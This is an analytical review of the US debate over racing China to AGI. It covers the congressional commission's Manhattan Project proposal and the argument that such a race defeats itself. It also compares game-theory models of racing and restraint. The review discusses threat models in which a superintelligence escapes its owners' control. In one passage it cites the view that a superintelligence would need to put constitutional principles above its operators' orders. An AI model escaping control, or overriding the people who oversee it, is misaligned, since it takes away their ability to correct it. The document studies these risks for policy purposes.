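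The commission receives classified briefings, so it might have had secret evidence. But Kuiken stressed that the country should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover a Chinese lead, and he probably would not have said this if they had already discovered one.

The commission's defenders can also fairly say that its job is to study China, and that a recommendation only starts a discussion in Congress. Kuiken said the commissioners had left the contracts to the executive branch. The commissioners could also have argued that a single national project would be safer than several labs racing each other, because its director could stop it without losing to a domestic competitor. Harris and Harris later proposed a similar project, in which officials responsible for control would help approve the riskiest training runs. The commission's text, however, does not make anyone responsible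 for stopping the project.

### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

Kuiken defended the comparison by saying that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program both reached their goals through contracts with industry, and that an AGI project would do the same. That is true, but it concerns only procurement. Helberg's example of public-private cooperation was even more modest. According to ThePrint, he suggested speeding up permits for data centres, which need a great deal of power. If this was what the commissioners had in mind, the name "Manhattan Project" greatly overstated their proposal.

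Ball thought the comparison to the Manhattan Project misled people about what AGI would be. That project set out to build a handful of bombs, whereas AGI might be more like electricity or the computer, which every modern military needs but uses mainly to make, move and direct its weapons. A crash program to invent something like electricity would be strange. Ball also pointed out that many of the military uses described in the report, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, probably don't depend on large general-purpose models. The commission therefore needed to show that such models would provide a decisive military advantage, but it didn't try to.

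Ball also doubted that a government would know what to buy. In late 2024 it was unclear whether developers should train ever larger models or give models more computing power while they work on a problem. The two approaches need different data centres in different places. Training can happen almost anywhere, but Ball thought the centres that answer users' requests should be near large cities. Developers had to spend exponentially more on training for each further gain in how well a model predicts text, and he expected the next generation of large models to disappoint. His doubt about larger models carries less weight now because AI has advanced so quickly since then. His point about procurement is harder to dismiss, because a project with first claim on the nation's chips could commit them all to the wrong design.

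Ball's most awkward question for the commission was whether the United States would win. He cited the analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a one-gigawatt data centre in about six months and gather its chips there, which it had not yet tried. If so, an American crash program would challenge China at rapid, state-directed construction, one of the things China does best. Ball also asked who would lead the project, whether the labs would have to merge, whether their many foreign employees could stay, and how any of this fitted with the government's antitrust cases against the same companies. He deliberately left safety aside, so his objections should trouble even someone who gives no weight to loss of control.

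The history of the atomic bomb also gives little reason to expect a lasting lead. The Manhattan Project finished first, but the United States lost its monopoly four years later, much as Danzig would have predicted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with the help of stolen designs.

Lovely preferred the precedent of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union and built up the country's forces in response. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. The parallel is a good reason to be wary of unchecked claims, but it doesn't show that this one is false. Satellites eventually made it possible to count missiles on the ground, but a training run inside a data centre is much harder to see from outside, so Kuiken's argument from surprise has some merit.

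### The reports of 2025 and 2026

A year later, the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) did not include a crash program for AGI among its proposals on chips, quantum technology, biotechnology and manufacturing. The commission put one recommendation about advanced technology competition with China in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot rule out that the annex includes such a program.

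The commission now applied the language of first-mover advantage to quantum computing. It wanted a national goal called "Quantum First", with a deadline of 2030 and three named uses: cryptography, drug discovery and new materials. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported the proposal. The commissioners feared "irreversible strategic consequences" if a rival came first, because much of the world's communications depends on encryption that a powerful quantum computer could break. The AGI recommendation had offered neither a deadline nor a mechanism. For the purposes of the quantum recommendation, the commissioners explicitly presumed that China was racing and probably hiding its best work. This repeats Kuiken's argument from surprise, but they now openly called it a presumption and tied it to a specific danger.

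On AI itself, the USCC concentrated on holding China back. It recommended that Chinese customers be able to use the most advanced chips that could still be legally exported only by renting them through the cloud, and that the companies renting them out have to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. The government would also require tracking technology on controlled chips to catch smuggling. Harris and colleagues had suggested a similar device in 2024, but theirs was meant to reveal large training runs. The commission's would show where a chip is, which has no bearing on whether anyone can control the system trained on it.

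The AGI proposal faded even though its defenders Schriver and Kuiken were the commission's chair and vice chair by the time of the next report. According to 观察者网, Kuiken called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation" in August 2026, when the commission released a report on Chinese data policy. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) followed on 18 November. One of its two technology chapters is about data. The other is the first part of a study of the AI "stack", the layers of chips, software and models that AI runs on, and the control at issue is China's control over those layers.

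According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report contains 30 recommendations. The commission wants independent security assessments before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. This requirement looks like a milder version of the DX rating, since both would give American AI priority access to scarce supplies.

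Radio Free Asia's short news story mentions neither a race to AGI nor loss of control. The story could easily have omitted a paragraph about control, but it was unlikely to omit a renewed call for a Manhattan Project, given the attention the first one received. The commission has therefore probably dropped the call. That would not mean the self-defeat claim has gained traction, because there is no sign that the commissioners came to fear losing control of what they had wanted to build.

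*Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper by the USCC's own staff, suggests a different reason. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but it argues that China could gain an advantage in AI even if American controls on training chips succeed, because Chinese manufacturers can run open models on modest hardware and collect industrial data as they go. If that is right, the United States could win a race to train the most powerful model and still fall behind in using AI.

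## The argument that a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The paper appeared in December 2024, a month after the congressional commission called for a crash program. Corin Katzke works at the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman at the University of Oxford. For the sake of argument, they accepted the assumptions of people who want to race, that superintelligence is coming and would be decisive, and examined what follows from them.

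The argument is hard for its targets to dismiss, because if they reply that superintelligence would be too weak to threaten its owner or China, they also give up the main reason to build it quickly. But it has little force against people who want to race for a different reason, such as economic growth.

### Premises and conclusion

In outline, Katzke and Futerman argue as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
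2. States act above all to survive, and they understand what superintelligence would do for whoever builds it first.
3. If both of these are true, a race brings a serious risk of great-power war, of losing control of the system, and of ending liberal democracy in a democratic country that wins.
4. Each of these outcomes would destroy the security that the state was racing for.
5. So states would do better to hold back together than to race, and have reason to race only if they expect others to.

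Katzke and Futerman think the first premise holds only if superintelligence brings a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still destroy an American city in return is not at America's mercy. Some advocates of racing expect this to happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

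The second premise comes from defensive realism, a theory of international relations in which states mainly seek security, not conquest.

### How each danger arises

According to this argument, the race would start a war before either country had built a superintelligence. China and the United States now refrain from attacking each other partly because either could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might let one country prevent the other from retaliating, for example by disabling its forces through cyberattacks. Chinese leaders who expected the United States to gain this ability would have to act before the American system was finished, because afterwards they could no longer threaten to retaliate.

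An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal for China. Katzke and Futerman think Beijing might instead gamble on cyberattacks, conventional strikes or even a small nuclear strike against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the war would stay limited. American advocates of racing add to Beijing's fears by openly describing their goal. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of America's supremacy after the Soviet collapse.

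Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race to superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and they reject all three. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat. The United States might keep its project secret, but foreign spies could track the data centres, power supplies and researchers it needed, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that happens only in a close race, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. The first objection is too hasty, since a state might race in order to finish before its rival notices what superintelligence could do. The other two are more convincing.

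Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall probability of losing control, but they argue that the first premise makes it both worse and more likely. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's, which makes losing control of it worse. Loss of control would also be more likely because a decisive system has to outclass every rival AI as well as every army. This suggests that its abilities grew very fast, perhaps because AI had taken over AI research. Methods that controlled the previous system might fail on one many times more capable, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. Competition would also draw people and computing power away from control research.

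Only this last step is about racing itself. Even a state with no rivals would face a system stronger than its own army, and perhaps one that improved too fast to control. Katzke and Futerman therefore have a stronger case against building superintelligence at all than against building it quickly. That suits their purpose, because they favour nobody building it for now. Their argument is less useful to an official choosing between a fast national project and a slow one.

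A superintelligence that works and obeys its operators would endanger democracy. Whoever directs it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over foreign states. A coup would become far easier, and democracy would survive only if those few people wanted it to. Katzke and Futerman note that we may want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A superintelligence would likewise have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Deciding which principles to include and how to build them in takes time and public debate, which a secret crash program doesn't allow.

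A state has to avoid all three dangers to win anything. Katzke and Futerman give no probabilities, but even an 80% chance of avoiding each one would leave only a 51% chance of avoiding them all.

### Three versions of the claim

People who call a race self-defeating can mean three different things, and only one of them depends on loss of control.

The claim that a race to superintelligence defeats itself may mean that the winner cannot control the superintelligence it builds. A government can reject this if it is confident that its engineers have worked out how to control it.

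The claim that a race to superintelligence defeats itself may mean that rivals will attack before anyone wins. This only requires rivals to believe that the system would work, and does not depend on loss of control. The danger of attack is greatest if everyone expects the United States to keep control, because China would fear a superintelligence that obeys the US government, so progress on control could make an attack more likely.

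The claim that a race to superintelligence defeats itself may also mean that winning destroys what the state set out to defend, because people could use the superintelligence to seize power. They could do this only if it obeyed them, so this version of the argument assumes that control succeeds.

A state therefore cannot avoid all three dangers by making its systems more obedient. Obedience protects the state from its own systems, but it also gives more power to whoever gives the orders and gives rivals more reason for alarm.

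Later papers emphasize different dangers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still warn of war and loss of control, but their third main danger is that the United States might lose the race. They mention the threat to democracy only briefly, noting that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the related idea that countries should give up regulating AI to win. It argues that deregulation would spread dangerous technology and give adversaries new weaknesses to exploit.

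### Why an agreement might work

Katzke and Futerman admit that a state may race even though it knows the dangers. In their example, the United States is 90% confident that it can control a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would be just as bad whether or not China could control it. A state that cares only about its own survival will then build its own.

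Restraint makes sense in this example if something lowers the 20% to less than 10%. It also makes sense if racing is more dangerous than in the example. If racing also carries a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, its total risk rises to 23.5%, and the United States should hold back even without any promise from China.

This is why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other. It is also why they think inspections need not be perfect, since the worse a race would be, the more doubt a state can tolerate about the other side's restraint. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, makes the same point.

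Much depends on whether US officials believe China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, like Kyle Chan in his testimony to Congress, see little sign that China is trying to get there first. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a one-sided moratorium, has pointed to Alibaba head Eddie Wu's announced plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026). But Wu does not speak for the Chinese state.

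Arms control often fails because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying without learning its other military secrets. It works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the economy does not depend on the technology. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both, because building it would take the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on it yet. A state could keep its military AI in separate buildings so that inspectors learned nothing about it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could catch what satellites missed.

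This part of the argument is hard to reconcile with the first premise. A decisive system needs a sudden leap, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself, but that leap could happen inside data centres a country had already built for commercial use, leaving nothing new to detect by satellite. Katzke and Futerman concede in a note that much more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make an agreement harder to verify. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They place more hope in joint safety research, which would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it. The agreement Katzke and Futerman want might therefore work for only some years.

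### Whether a lead buys safety

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner treats the danger of losing control as a reason to race. He argues that only a healthy lead would give democracies a "margin of error" when superintelligence arrives, because the leader could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to work on alignment. Harris and Harris took a similar view in 2025. If they are right, the extra danger from haste (*d*) could be negative.

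Katzke and Futerman reply by drawing on their argument about war. A lead long enough to be useful gives rivals reason to attack, while in a race close enough that rivals would rather compete, the leader has no time to spare. This argument holds only if rivals are willing and able to attack, and Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they are. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over what looks like harmless research. They add that leaders could become more willing to attack if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

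The range between a hopeless race and a close one is also wide. If China were a year behind, it might still hope to catch up through theft or luck, and so might neither attack nor give up. The United States would then have a real lead, and Aschenbrenner's plan could work.

But the plan could work only if the pause were long enough to solve alignment, and nobody knows how long that will take. A leader who is a year ahead could pause for six months, but no plausible lead would allow a pause of five years. The leader would also have to keep its models from being stolen, and then go through with the pause. Officials who had argued for years that the lead was vital would have to give up part of it without knowing exactly how far behind China was. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about alignment. They also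 find it unclear how Washington would use its lead to bring about the international safety regime that Aschenbrenner wants, since this would require intimidating Beijing or overthrowing its government without unacceptable losses.

Aschenbrenner has shown that a lead could improve safety under the right government, but not that racing usually would. His case is strongest for a country that is already well ahead and only needs to protect its position, and weakest for a crash program like the commission's, which had no provision for stopping.

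### If the premises are false

If superintelligence strengthened a state gradually, Katzke and Futerman argue, the state's lead would rarely become decisive, because rivals would see it coming in time to interfere and the technology would spread across borders. That would remove the reason for a desperate race. But slow progress would also weaken the case against racing, because developers would have time to test their methods of control and China would have less cause to attack. States would still compete for a first-mover advantage, which Katzke and Futerman accept. They say the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. In practice, though, a lab that improves its models every few months may end up in that race without anyone deciding to enter it.

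Leaders may also believe that superintelligence would give them an advantage without believing that they could lose control of it. The second premise requires them to understand both, yet the commission's chapter on AI left out loss of control. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and give the example of viruses, which were hard to imagine before modern medicine.

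Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy are unlikely to start a war over it, but also unlikely to guard against losing control of it. Leaders who believe it is possible might not guard against this either. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* finds that a state's interest in a moratorium depends mainly on how much harm it thinks a loss of control would do, and reports signs that this perceived harm is increasing.

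Finally, Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive, but a president or a party might welcome the concentration of power they describe, even if it is bad for citizens. This objection does not apply to the other two dangers, because rulers would also suffer from a nuclear war or an AI that nobody controls, but it makes the threat to democracy a poor basis for an agreement. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, has no liberal democracy to protect, although its leaders might fear that whoever ran the project would overthrow them.

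### Biological weapons as a test

Governments have previously faced a weapon that might escape its user's control. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, saying they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The government destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons.

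The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program instead of keeping the agreement it had signed. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Central Committee had approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971. The program grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities. Some were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely.

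The United States and the Soviet Union may have judged the military value of biological weapons differently for reasons that had little to do with control. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the United States closed its program because it "lacked military usefulness". The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little. Many senior Soviet officers also thought nuclear weapons were far superior, and in the late 1960s the Soviet high command reportedly considered ending its own biological weapons program as unproductive.

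The program survived because it had powerful sponsors. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted to bring genetic engineering to a country that had fallen far behind in biology. He won support by stressing that genetic engineering could be used in weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the program, wanted it to continue. Zilinskas pieced this together from interviews and memoirs because the Soviet documents remain secret.

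After each accident, the state tried to keep the danger away from its cities and went on making the weapons. In 1937 a scientist at an earlier Soviet institute caught plague and carried it to Moscow, where he and two others died. The authorities moved the institute to an island. Smallpox virus escaped during an open-air test in the early 1970s. Anthrax spores leaked from a plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the government then moved production to Kazakhstan.

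Scientists who had worked on the program told Zilinskas they thought commanders might have used smallpox to kill Americans who survived a nuclear war, but would have avoided contagious agents against China, because an epidemic there could spread to neighbouring countries. These scientists lacked the clearance to see war plans, and Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Their accounts still suggest that an uncontrollable weapon was less attractive when its harm might reach the Soviet Union. Against the United States, a disease that nobody could stop might even have been useful, because an ocean lay in between and almost all of the Soviet population was vaccinated against smallpox.

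So a state can still value a weapon it cannot control, as the Soviet Union valued smallpox. But the Soviet case is a weak guide to superintelligence, because an escaped AI could copy itself across the internet, and a state could not count on distance or a vaccine for protection. A government that believed this should value superintelligence much less than Soviet planners valued smallpox. On the other hand, Nixon gave up biological weapons, which he thought he did not need, and a government that expects superintelligence to be decisive would find it far harder to give up.

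The case is more troubling for Katzke and Futerman's hopes of an agreement, because they expect trust to grow as states watch each other comply. The United States let American and foreign reporters watch it destroy its weapons, yet the KGB told Soviet scientists that the American program continued. American agencies had also fed Moscow false reports of a secret program, though Leitenberg concluded that these did not influence the Soviet decision. Zilinskas thinks senior Soviet intelligence officials must have known the Americans had stopped. If so, mistrust was only part of the problem, because some powerful Soviet officials wanted the weapons whatever the United States did.

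The treaty also had no inspections, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed a British proposal for them. A nominally civilian organisation housed much of the Soviet program, and Britain and the United States did not formally ask Moscow to close the program until 1990, after the director of a major facility had defected. Katzke and Futerman could fairly reply that laboratories are much easier to disguise than giant data centres, but that reply holds only as long as building a superintelligence requires them.

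## Game models of the race

A state can use inspections to check whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but they are useful only if the state itself would rather keep the agreement than break it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help identify when it would. Comparing the gain from haste (*a*V) with its danger (*d*L) treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. In a game model, both states choose, and the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither state could do better by changing only its own.

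### Two dilemmas

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whether or not the other talks, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. A promise to keep silent doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

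The other game is the trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side holds back only if it expects the other to. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the other to stay waits for the stag, and one who doesn't goes after a rabbit. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, though both hunters prefer the stag.

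In a prisoner's dilemma, diplomats need penalties or rewards large enough to make restraint worthwhile, whereas in a trust dilemma restraint is already worthwhile and they need only convince each side that the other is holding back. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) addresses the trust problem. It proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, on the grounds that restraint is rational only for a state confident enough that its rival is also constrained. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and calls mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. That is true in a trust dilemma only if each state has that confidence, and it is false in a prisoner's dilemma.

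### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it gets 100, and its rival gets −100. If there is a catastrophe, neither state wins and each gets −D. The probability of catastrophe is 0.2 if one state races and 0.3 if both do. A state that races alone finishes first, and if both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

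Suppose a state expects its rival to hold back. Racing gives it an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing D, for an average payoff of 80 − 0.2D. Holding back has a payoff of 0, so racing is the better choice if D is below 400.

Now suppose the state expects its rival to race. Holding back gives it an 80% chance of −100 and a 20% chance of losing D, or −80 − 0.2D on average. If it races too, its possible wins and losses cancel out in the 70% of cases without a catastrophe, leaving a 30% chance of losing D, or −0.3D on average. Racing is the better reply if D is below 800.

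If D is below 400, racing is always the better choice, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 400 and 800, it is a trust dilemma. Above 800, restraint is always the better choice, even against a rival that races, because the extra danger from racing too outweighs the better chance of winning. The table gives one example of each.

| What happens | Average payoff if D = 200 | If D = 600 | If D = 1,000 |
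|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The state races alone | 40 | −40 | −120 |
| Only its rival races | −120 | −200 | −280 |
| Both race | −60 | −180 | −300 |

A state in the trust dilemma can hold back without being sure that its rival will too. Holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival races is below 2 − 800/D, which is two-thirds if D is 600 and about 22% if D is 450. This fits Katzke and Futerman's view that inspections need not be perfect, but it also means that an agreement between states that are only slightly afraid of a catastrophe would need very good inspections.

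The size of a catastrophe, D, affects a state's choice only if the choice changes the probability of the catastrophe. In the illustration, racing alone raises the probability from 0 to 0.2, and joining a race raises it from 0.2 to 0.3. If a second racer added no danger, a state whose rival was already racing would race too, however large D was. Much of the disagreement between the published models comes from how they treat this second racer.

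### Skimping on safety

Developers more often decide how much safety work to skip than whether to race or stop. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the decision about safety work in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute five years before Danzig's report.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who succeeds, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

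If μ is large, the most capable team is usually too far ahead for the others to catch up by cutting safety, but if μ is small, cutting safety can easily decide the race. When no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or total safety if that figure is 1 or more. When the figure is below 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity.

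Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge also raises the danger. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader with a rival close behind then takes almost no precautions. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.5:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
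|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% |

With five teams instead of two, the 25% in the top row rises to 70%. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. At lower enmity (right-hand column), it can even be slightly safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

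Every team in this model has to build, so the model can't be used to assess a pause. It implies that teams take more care when they fear a worse disaster. Enmity (*e*) is the difference in payoff between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster, so making the disaster worse has the same effect as making the teams friendlier. With the payoffs in the illustration, raising D from 200 to 600 would lower *e* from about 0.67 to 0.29.

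### When the danger outweighs the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game between two countries. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. The model assumes that one of them will succeed. The first country to do so gets *A*, and the second gets *B*, which is smaller but still positive because the second country can adopt the technology later. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which covers misuse and conflict between great powers as well as loss of control. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, below one-half, of finishing first.

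If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country can raise its chance of being first from one-half to 1 − *x* by accelerating. The expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), where A is the payoff for finishing first and B the payoff for finishing second. If this gain is greater than *c*, the expected loss from accelerating, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game has the structure of a trust dilemma (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game). Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.25. The gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 80, or 20, so mutual restraint is stable if *c* is above 20. A 10% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 300 would meet that condition, since *c* would be 30.

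Abraham and colleagues overstate how hard restraint is when they describe this result in words. They write that cooperation becomes stable when the perceived cost exceeds the first-mover advantage, which is 80 in this example. In their formula, the cost has to exceed only part of that advantage, because accelerating improves a country's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. That part is never more than half, so any cost above 40 is enough to make cooperation stable.

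Mutual acceleration, by contrast, remains stable however large *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both incur the loss *c*, and the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. The model therefore has no equivalent of the range above 800 in the illustration, where a state holds back even if its rival races. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

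Restraint in the model is also fairly undemanding. Both countries keep developing AGI, one of them succeeds, and careful development carries no risk of catastrophe. If careful development were also dangerous, both countries might do better to stop, but the model doesn't include that option.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, models the case where restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. If neither side builds it, nothing changes. If both build it, each is equally likely to win. Winning is worth W and losing is worth −W. The winner loses control of its system with probability P(Doom), which lowers both sides' payoffs by D.

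A side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − P)W − PD, where P is P(Doom), W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. The payoff is negative, and the game is a trust dilemma, when P exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Despite their titles, the essay and the RAND report nearly agree, since both find a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is small and a trust dilemma when it is larger.

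The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued online that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so the loser has no chance to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence would work only if P(Doom) were well above 50%. The author replies that building a superintelligence should be compared with launching nuclear weapons, not building them. In the essay's example, a country that strikes first loses 2 through retaliation, so it prefers peace if it expects peace. If it expects an attack, it loses 4 by striking and 5 by waiting, so it strikes. This is also a trust dilemma, and nuclear deterrence has worked despite it.

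Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good. One of the essay's readers pointed out that some people could hold this view. Someone who expected a superintelligence to put the resources of the universe to good use might value winning as highly as they fear extinction. A leader might also hope that it would cure ageing, and so see racing as a way to avoid their own death. The author replied that most government officials are not thinking about life extension.

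The author also correctly notes that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, but the fear of losing still affects how much trust an agreement needs. On the essay's assumptions, if P(Doom) is 20% and doom is six times as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back as long as the chance that its rival races is below one-third. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, that chance would have to be below one-fifth. Ash's worry about a rival building in secret is therefore a good reason to demand strict inspections, though it doesn't turn the race back into a prisoner's dilemma.

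### Repeated choices and sabotage

States decide repeatedly whether to race. If two states play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, theory predicts that they will race every time. Neither has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. If there may always be another round, the threat of future punishment can deter both from racing.

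AGI doesn't quite fit either case, because nobody knows when it will arrive but its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore suppose that in each round there is a probability *p* that nobody builds AGI. In that case both countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. Call a country's return C if both keep to the baseline pace, and F if it accelerates alone. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

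((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*) < C − F.

In the earlier example, accelerating gains a country 20. If *c* is 15, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. With a 90% chance each round that AGI does not arrive, restraint is stable as long as it earns about 0.6 more per round than accelerating does. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn 5 more per round. It might well earn less than accelerating, since a country whose companies release better AI sooner may sell more of it.

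Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If interim returns are the same at either pace, their condition for restraint reduces to *c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(A − B). With *p* at 90%, a cost above 2 is now enough, instead of 20. A country that cheats can benefit from its head start for only one round, in which AGI will probably not arrive, and it starts a race that will eventually cost it *c*.

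This is the most hopeful result in any of the models, but it requires each country to detect cheating within one round, and it weakens as AGI gets closer. If *p* fell to 50%, the cost would have to be above 10. Abraham and colleagues keep *p* fixed but suggest that later work let it change as knowledge accumulates.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two economies would grow most if both countries cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition fiercer and less stable.

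Two RAND papers may reach different conclusions about repetition because the grim trigger works only if a country that has been cheated can still retaliate. A wonder weapon or a successful first strike might take away that ability, and Abraham and colleagues include neither among the players' choices. Root does find that cooperation on nonproliferation may become possible after adding the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. In both papers, cooperation depends on a danger that the two countries share.

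### Racing despite the danger

The bleakest model is in *The Suicide Region* (2025) by Tan, who works on finance. A May 2026 revision is titled *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Investors in a risky new technology usually gain by waiting because they can learn from others' mistakes, but Tan argues that waiting has no such benefit when one developer's mistake ruins everyone.

Let V be the value of a working AGI, π the probability that it is aligned, D the harm a catastrophe would do to each state, and I the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other state gets no share of the prize but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −(1 − π)D. Because the catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, leading is better than following whenever V is greater than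 I/π, however large D is.

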